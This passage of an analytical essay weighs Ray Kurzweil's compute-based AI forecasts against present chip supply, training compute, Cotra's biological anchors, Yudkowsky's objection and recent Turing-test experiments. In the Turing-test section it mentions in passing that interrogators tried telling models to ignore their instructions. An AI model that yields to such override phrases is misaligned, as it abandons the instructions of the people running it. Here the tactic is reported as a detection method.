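| Brain figure (cps) | All human brains (cps) | Ratio with chapter 3's mid-2040s price | Ratio with the formula's 2045 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 10^24 | 100 billion | 2.4 billion |
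| 10^16 | 10^26 | 1 billion | 24 million |
| 10^19 | 10^29 | 1 million | 24,000 |

The lower estimate happens to resolve the disagreement with the appendix, because the formula then passes a billion in 2044. With the upper bound, it passes a billion in 2055. The date moves by only a few years, as he claimed, but 24,000 and 100 billion would mean very different worlds in 2045.

### The ratio at the growth seen since 2005

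The slower growth of computing per dollar lowers the ratio much more. If Kurzweil's 2024 chart continues at one doubling every 16 months, $1,000 will buy about 10^19 cps in 2045. With a trillion dollars of spending and the original brain figure, the ratio is about 120 instead of a billion. Starting from the average AI chip of late 2025 and doubling every 1.7 years gives a ratio of about 5. $1,000 would buy 10^26 cps in about 2076 under the first projection and about 2092 under the second.

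Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's AI chips have the combined computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so the total is about 3 × 10^22, enough for three million brains at 10^16 cps each. Kurzweil's figure for all of humanity, 10^26 cps, is over 3,000 times larger. Epoch's estimate leaves out ordinary computers.

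AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil counts the computers made in a year when he should count all those in use. The two counts differ little when growth is fast. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the stock at the end of that year was new.

The AI computing capacity added in 2025 was 2.7 times that added in 2024. If production kept growing at that rate, it would reach 10^26 operations per second in about 2034, close to Kurzweil's prediction of the early 2030s. But performance per dollar improves by only about 50% a year, so buyers would have to spend well over $10 trillion a year on AI chips by then. If they spent the $1 trillion a year that Kurzweil assumed, production would reach 10^26 in about 2041.

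Electricity is another obstacle to a billionfold ratio. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the hardware in Epoch AI's estimate needs over 10 gigawatts. At that efficiency, 10^35 cps would take roughly 200,000 times the power of all the sunlight reaching Earth. Chips will become more efficient, but even if each calculation erased only one bit and used the minimum energy physics allows for that, the machines made in one year would use about 80 times the electricity the world now generates.

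Kurzweil saw this problem, and in chapter 3 he proposes reversible computing, which has no such minimum because it avoids erasing information. Researchers had demonstrated small reversible circuits by 2005, but today's AI chips don't work this way. His 2045 figure therefore depends on a different kind of computer as well as a much lower price.

### What a billion times more computing would mean

Kurzweil calls the result a billionfold increase in intelligence, although he has calculated only an increase in computing. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) doubts that more computing by itself brings more intelligence. He adapts an idea from the writer Vernor Vinge, that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Walsh expects machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but not to improve at a runaway rate.

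The dog is a poor comparison for Kurzweil's forecast because machines in that forecast already have the full range of human intelligence by 2029. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) similarly replies that the possibility of brain emulation undermines the argument. A person who thought a million times faster could do a year's thinking in about half a minute, which would be a huge advantage even without deeper insight.

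Walsh is more persuasive when he points out that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. If each tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount of ability, a billionfold increase adds nine equal steps, which could be a lot or a little. Lanier's point about problems that outgrow faster computers applies here too. If a program has to try every combination of a set of yes-or-no choices, a computer a billion times faster can handle only about 30 more choices in the same time.

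The philosopher David Thorstad raises the same difficulty about the past. Fifty years of doubling every two years multiplies computing by about 33 million. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) asks what notion of intelligence could make it true that artificial agents became 33 million times more intelligent in that time, and still support the conclusions people want to draw. According to a *Summary* of his paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, he thinks better hardware has brought diminishing returns in intelligence. If so, AI may still have improved greatly, but we can't read the size of the improvement directly from the price of computing.

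Kurzweil's examples are clearer about speed than about intelligence. In his 2001 essay, he imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, and concludes that a year would be like a millennium for them. The speed alone accounts for the millennium, and he never explains what the greater intelligence would add.

The ratio makes most sense as an amount of mental work. If 10^16 cps and the right software are enough for one human-level mind, then 10^35 cps can run 10^19 of them, or a billion for every person on Earth. That would be a major change, and this reading doesn't require a scale for intelligence. But it also makes Kurzweil's rejection of the early 2030s harder to defend. If the computers built in a single year could do as much mental work as all of humanity, they would probably transform the economy and science long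 before the ratio reached a billion.

### The 2024 version of 2045

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil keeps the 2045 date but describes the event from the point of view of a single mind. He predicts that in the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of their neocortex to computers in the cloud, which will add layers of virtual neurons. By then, he writes, the artificial parts of a mind will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological parts. By 2045 they will have extended the mind "many millions-fold", and he now uses "the Singularity" to mean this expansion.

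The size of the expansion Kurzweil predicts has varied from trillions to a billion to millions, while the year has stayed at 2045. He hasn't entirely dropped the billion figure, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as expecting people to multiply their intelligence "a billion fold" by then. *The Prophet*, a review of his book in The New Republic, calls his Singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design". His reasons for changing the number may be innocent, but a forecast that allows such different amounts of change is hard to test.

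A millionfold expansion is much closer to what current trends could produce. If computing per dollar doubles every 16 months, a million times 10^16 cps would cost about $830,000 per person in 2045. With the lower brain estimate of 10^14 cps, the cost would be about $8,300. Neither price includes the connection to the brain, and cheaper computing does not by itself make that connection possible.

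## How AI developed compared with the forecast

The leading AI systems of 2026 are language models, neural networks that produce text. Nobody derived them from brain scans, and they don't run on $1,000 computers. A company trains each one on thousands of chips for months. In the first stage, called pretraining, the network predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and the computer adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learnt, to improve the next prediction. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing code, and the computer strengthens whatever led to good results.

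Kurzweil had counted on methods that learn from examples, but his forecast did not account for the operations used in training, better algorithms that reduce them, or companies willing to spend far more than $1,000.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these include models that set records, and that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Kaplan's remark that many used "considerably less" and adds that the limit also covers reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replies there that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

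The $1,000 machine that Kurzweil forecast for 2020, running at 10^16 cps, would need more than 300 years to perform the 10^26 operations in such a run. A thousand dollars' worth of the average AI chips of late 2025 would need about 18,000 years, even with 8-bit numbers.

A company can exceed the speed of a single chip by buying more of them. Nesov guesses that training one of Anthropic's Opus models took about as much computing as a training run on 25,000 Nvidia H100s. With 16-bit numbers, those chips have a combined peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^19 operations per second, or 2,500 times Kurzweil's brain figure. If the average chip of late 2025 lasts three years, 10^26 operations at full speed use up about $6 million of hardware. With 16-bit numbers and chips running at 40% of their peak speed, the figure rises to about $30 million, which is modest for a large company. This excludes electricity,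 salaries and failed experiments.

This explains why the late arrival of the $1,000 brain did so little to hold AI back.

### Thirty years at 10^16

The brain figure can be converted into a training total by treating a person's life as one long training run. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain performing 10^16 calculations per second would perform about 10^25 in that time, a tenth of Kaplan's limit of 10^26. The closeness of these totals is not enough to show that Kurzweil's figure was about right.

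The comparison can't support that conclusion, because Kaplan gives only an upper limit. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, gives lifetime totals of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. All of these totals are at or below the limit, so the comparison is as consistent with a brain figure a thousand times smaller than Kurzweil's as it is with his own.

Training totals also rise quickly from year to year. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train in 2020, and Nesov expects Anthropic's next very large model to take around 1.5 × 10^27. With growth this fast, training totals were going to pass 10^25 at some point, regardless of how much computation the brain performs.

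The total also doesn't determine what a model can do. Radar Digital gives scores for three versions of Claude Sonnet on Anthropic's internal index of abilities. The versions were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but they scored 130, 133 and 140, apparently because their later training differed. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored lower, at 137 compared with 149.

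A model and a person also learn from very different material. Nesov's guesses about an Opus model's size and training imply that it learnt from roughly 27 trillion tokens. Someone who heard or read 50,000 words a day would take in about 550 million words in thirty years. But people also learn from sight and touch, and they are born with a brain that evolution has already shaped, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

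Kurzweil estimated the compute needed to run a brain, so a more direct test of his figure would use the compute needed to run a model. A language model performs about two operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter it uses for that token. Nesov guesses that the Opus model has 450 billion active parameters, so it would need about 10^12 operations per token. At 100 tokens a second, far faster than anyone talks, it would run at about 10^14 operations per second.

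An AI model that runs at 10^14 calculations per second uses a hundredth of Kurzweil's 2005 figure and matches his 2012 estimate for the neocortex. If such a model could do everything a person can, 10^16 would be too high. If it can't, the missing abilities might need much more computing or only better training, and we can't tell which from the number of calculations alone.

### Cotra's forecast and Yudkowsky's objection

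Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, filled the gap in Kurzweil's argument in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, which she defined as AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Her method also starts with a brain figure, but she uses it to estimate what training would cost:

1. **Running compute.** Cotra started with Carlsmith's work on the brain. She centred her estimate on 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times his central figure, because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than nature's.
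2. **Training compute.** She estimated the training total in several ways. The lowest total, about 10^24 operations, is what a brain performs while a person grows up. The highest, about 10^41, is what all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed. In between, she extrapolated from how much data neural networks of different sizes need.
3. **Affordability.** She projected the price of computing, the progress of algorithms and the largest sum anyone would spend on a training run. She then weighted the different totals by how plausible she found them.

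Cotra's median date was around 2050. She gave the lifetime total a weight of only 5%, and most of her other methods required far more computation. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and AI programs use computation so differently that knowing how much one uses barely helps in estimating how much the other needs. A brain also runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive in the year engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

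Yudkowsky also objected to the idea of a fixed threshold, arguing that the amount of computing needed falls as programmers learn more. He cited Moravec's 1988 forecast as an early example of the mistake. Moravec had estimated the brain's speed at 10^13 calculations per second and expected supercomputers to reach human-level ability by 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed in 2002, but human-level AI did not follow.

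Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied later in 2021 that he used Cotra's framework more to set bounds on the date than to find the exact year. This is a reasonable defence. It would be surprising if someone who could afford to run as much computation as evolution used still needed more, and the bound holds even if a clever programmer succeeds much sooner.

It helps Kurzweil less, because his forecast treats 10^16 as a fixed threshold. Cotra let the requirement fall as algorithms improved, although she seems to have underestimated that progress. Yudkowsky's argument that the threshold moves has held up well, since Kaplan attributes much of what models can now do with under 10^26 operations to algorithms.

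In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who now works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, discusses her colleagues' investigation into how much Anthropic's own AI speeds up its research. The company's formal threshold for "dramatic" acceleration is progress twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic said it might reach this soon, but Cotra thinks, based on the evidence, that it already has. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This argument is based on the measured pace of research and no longer needs an estimate of the brain's computing power.

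### Brains as a unit of measurement

Other writers still use 10^16, mostly as a unit. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, asks how much machine thinking a civilisation could power. He multiplies its total power by the share it devotes to computing and by the operations it gets per joule. He then divides the result by 10^16 FLOP/s, his central value for one brain, to make it easier to picture.

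At his assumed efficiency of 10^12 operations per joule, all the energy the world now uses would support 2 × 10^25 operations per second, equivalent to two billion brains. He estimates that the computing available for AI in 2024 was between 1.8 × 10^21 and 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s, or 180,000 to 1.1 million brains. He warns that the brain figure could be ten times too high or too low, and that using it as a unit of comparison doesn't imply that 10^16 FLOP/s reproduces a mind.

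Sharma bases the figure mainly on a 2021 paper by William Levy and Victoria Calvert and a count of events at synapses, rather than on Kurzweil's estimate from brain regions. It doesn't strongly confirm Kurzweil's estimate, because Sharma picks the middle of a published range from 10^15 to 10^17. He also misreports the synapse measurements by Bartol and colleagues as 4.7 distinguishable states, when they found 26 states, or 4.7 bits.

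*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) forecasts how many AI systems will have traits that make people consider their moral status, such as stable goals and a coherent personality. Shiller mostly counts individuals by the roles they fill, for example as a virtual friend, rather than counting computational operations. Counting operations would avoid the question of where one artificial individual ends and the next begins, but he notes that it requires a sense of what different numbers of operations mean. He expects that there could be hundreds of millions of these individuals by the early 2030s.

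### Five minutes with a machine

Kurzweil's measure of human-level AI is the Turing test, and language models have now passed several versions of it. In the best-known study, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) from the University of California San Diego, interrogators exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time and then chose which one was human.

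The published version, Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, describes 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each took part in eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human under questioning. A round lasted at most five minutes. Some of the models received only basic instructions, while others also received a persona, a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The 1,023 games that counted had a median of eight messages. The table gives the share in which the interrogator took the machine for the human:

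| System | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The researchers included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine. The interrogators usually spotted ELIZA, but they did worse than chance with GPT-4.5 when it used a persona.

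A later run had 205 participants and 396 games of 15 minutes, with a median of 22 messages per game. It tested LLaMa again and replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. The paper reports that three current systems reached at least 50% across its experiments, and GPT-5 must be one of them. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a smaller Finnish experiment. The researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of the 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three.

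These results show that people can't easily recognise a well-instructed model in a short chat. They are weaker evidence of human-level intelligence, because most interrogators didn't test for it. Of the five-minute games, 61% included small talk and only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators were right most often when they typed nonsense or tried tricks such as telling the model to ignore its instructions. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and that the models won partly by making human mistakes.

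Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, criticise the experiment's design. Participants switched between asking and answering, had no bonus for a correct verdict, and failed to identify even ELIZA as the machine about a quarter of the time. In their own version, each participant had one role and had to pass a quiz on the instructions, and both humans earned extra money if the interrogator found the machine. An ordinary language model that could pass a simple two-minute test failed this one, even though the test lasted only five minutes. Better incentives evidently help interrogators find the machine, but this second experiment is from early 2025, and newer models might do better.

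### The bet with Kapor

Kurzweil has agreed to a much harder test. In 2002 he bet Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, that a machine would pass it by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of conversation in all. The candidates may invent their life stories. The computer has to meet two conditions:

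- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

In two hours, a judge can teach the candidate a new game, return to a remark from the first ten minutes or work through a long problem. A model that passes for human in 15 minutes of small talk might fail at any of these. It might also reveal that it is a machine by knowing more than a person would, so failing the test wouldn't necessarily mean that it lacked intelligence.

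The ranking rule also depends heavily on luck. If the judges can't tell the candidates apart and rank them at random, the computer would meet the second condition only 9 times in 16, based on a calculation over all possible rankings. A session consists of at least three such trials, but the general rules don't state how many the computer must pass. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral member, has to settle such details.

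No machine appears to have passed under these rules so far, and the bet remains open. Kurzweil can call for a session before 2029 if he raises the money. In September 2025, the forecast for *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, was 85% in his favour, based on 524 forecasters. On a related Metaculus question, the median forecast for when a machine would pass a long, adversarial test with informed judges was April 2029.

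Kurzweil hasn't used weak evidence to claim that his forecast was right. In 2014, when the organisers of a contest announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, he published a transcript to show how poor the chatbot was. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

### Where 2029 stands

As of December 2026, Kurzweil's date for human-level AI looks much less far-fetched than it did in 1999 or 2005. Language models answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, write software and help with the research that produces newer models. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have used AI to find flaws in the encryption that protects the internet. But Kurzweil's idea of human-level AI also includes moving through the physical world.

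Kurzweil still stands by his forecast of 2029, but Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and successful forecasters, got a very different answer. It asked when AI would outperform professionals in the top tenth of their fields across non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median answer in its June 2026 results was 2050. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares these results with other predictions. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) for 2027, but Lee objects that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to grade the prediction.

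Definitions explain part of the gap between these dates. A machine could pass a two-hour chat test without being able to outperform top lawyers and engineers at a reasonable price. Still, 2050 looks late. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, but AI experts had underestimated progress, and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political events, had underestimated it even more. The institute's panel draws on both groups that underestimated progress.

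The forecasters who were wrong over 18 months may still be right about the next 24 years, and faster research may not speed up gains in ability by the same amount. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that OpenAI's models have improved at predicting text four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as in 2022–2025, while improvement on measures of what they can do has not sped up as much. On present evidence, Kurzweil has a good chance of winning his bet, but it is much less certain that a machine will have the full range of human intelligence by 2029.

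### If the date turns out to be right

If Kurzweil's date proved correct, it would be an impressive forecast, made nearly three decades ahead. It would also support his general view that cheaper computing and programs that learn would lead to human-level AI within a few decades.

If AI reached human level in 2029, as Kurzweil predicted, that would be very little evidence for his brain estimate of 10^16 calculations per second. He kept the 2029 date when he changed the estimate, and the date could also prove correct with a brain figure of 10^14 or 10^19, because companies choose how many chips to buy and researchers keep changing how much computing a task needs.

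His wider record is also a reason not to read too much into one success. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked volunteers to grade the predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and they rated a little over 40% of those for 2009 as true or weakly true (*Assessing Kurzweil: the results*, 2013). Kurzweil had scored himself at 86%. For specific claims made ten years ahead, 40% is respectable. When Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, volunteers judged more than half of them plainly false (*Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019: the results*, 2020).

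The decline in accuracy from Kurzweil's 2009 predictions to his 2019 ones suggests that his method gets less reliable over longer periods, and 2029 is ten years further out. This evidence is limited, because volunteers can disagree about vague wording and some of the failed predictions may come true later. If he is right about 2029, it will be because AI companies' spending and the use of methods that don't copy the brain made up for his errors about cheap hardware and brain research.
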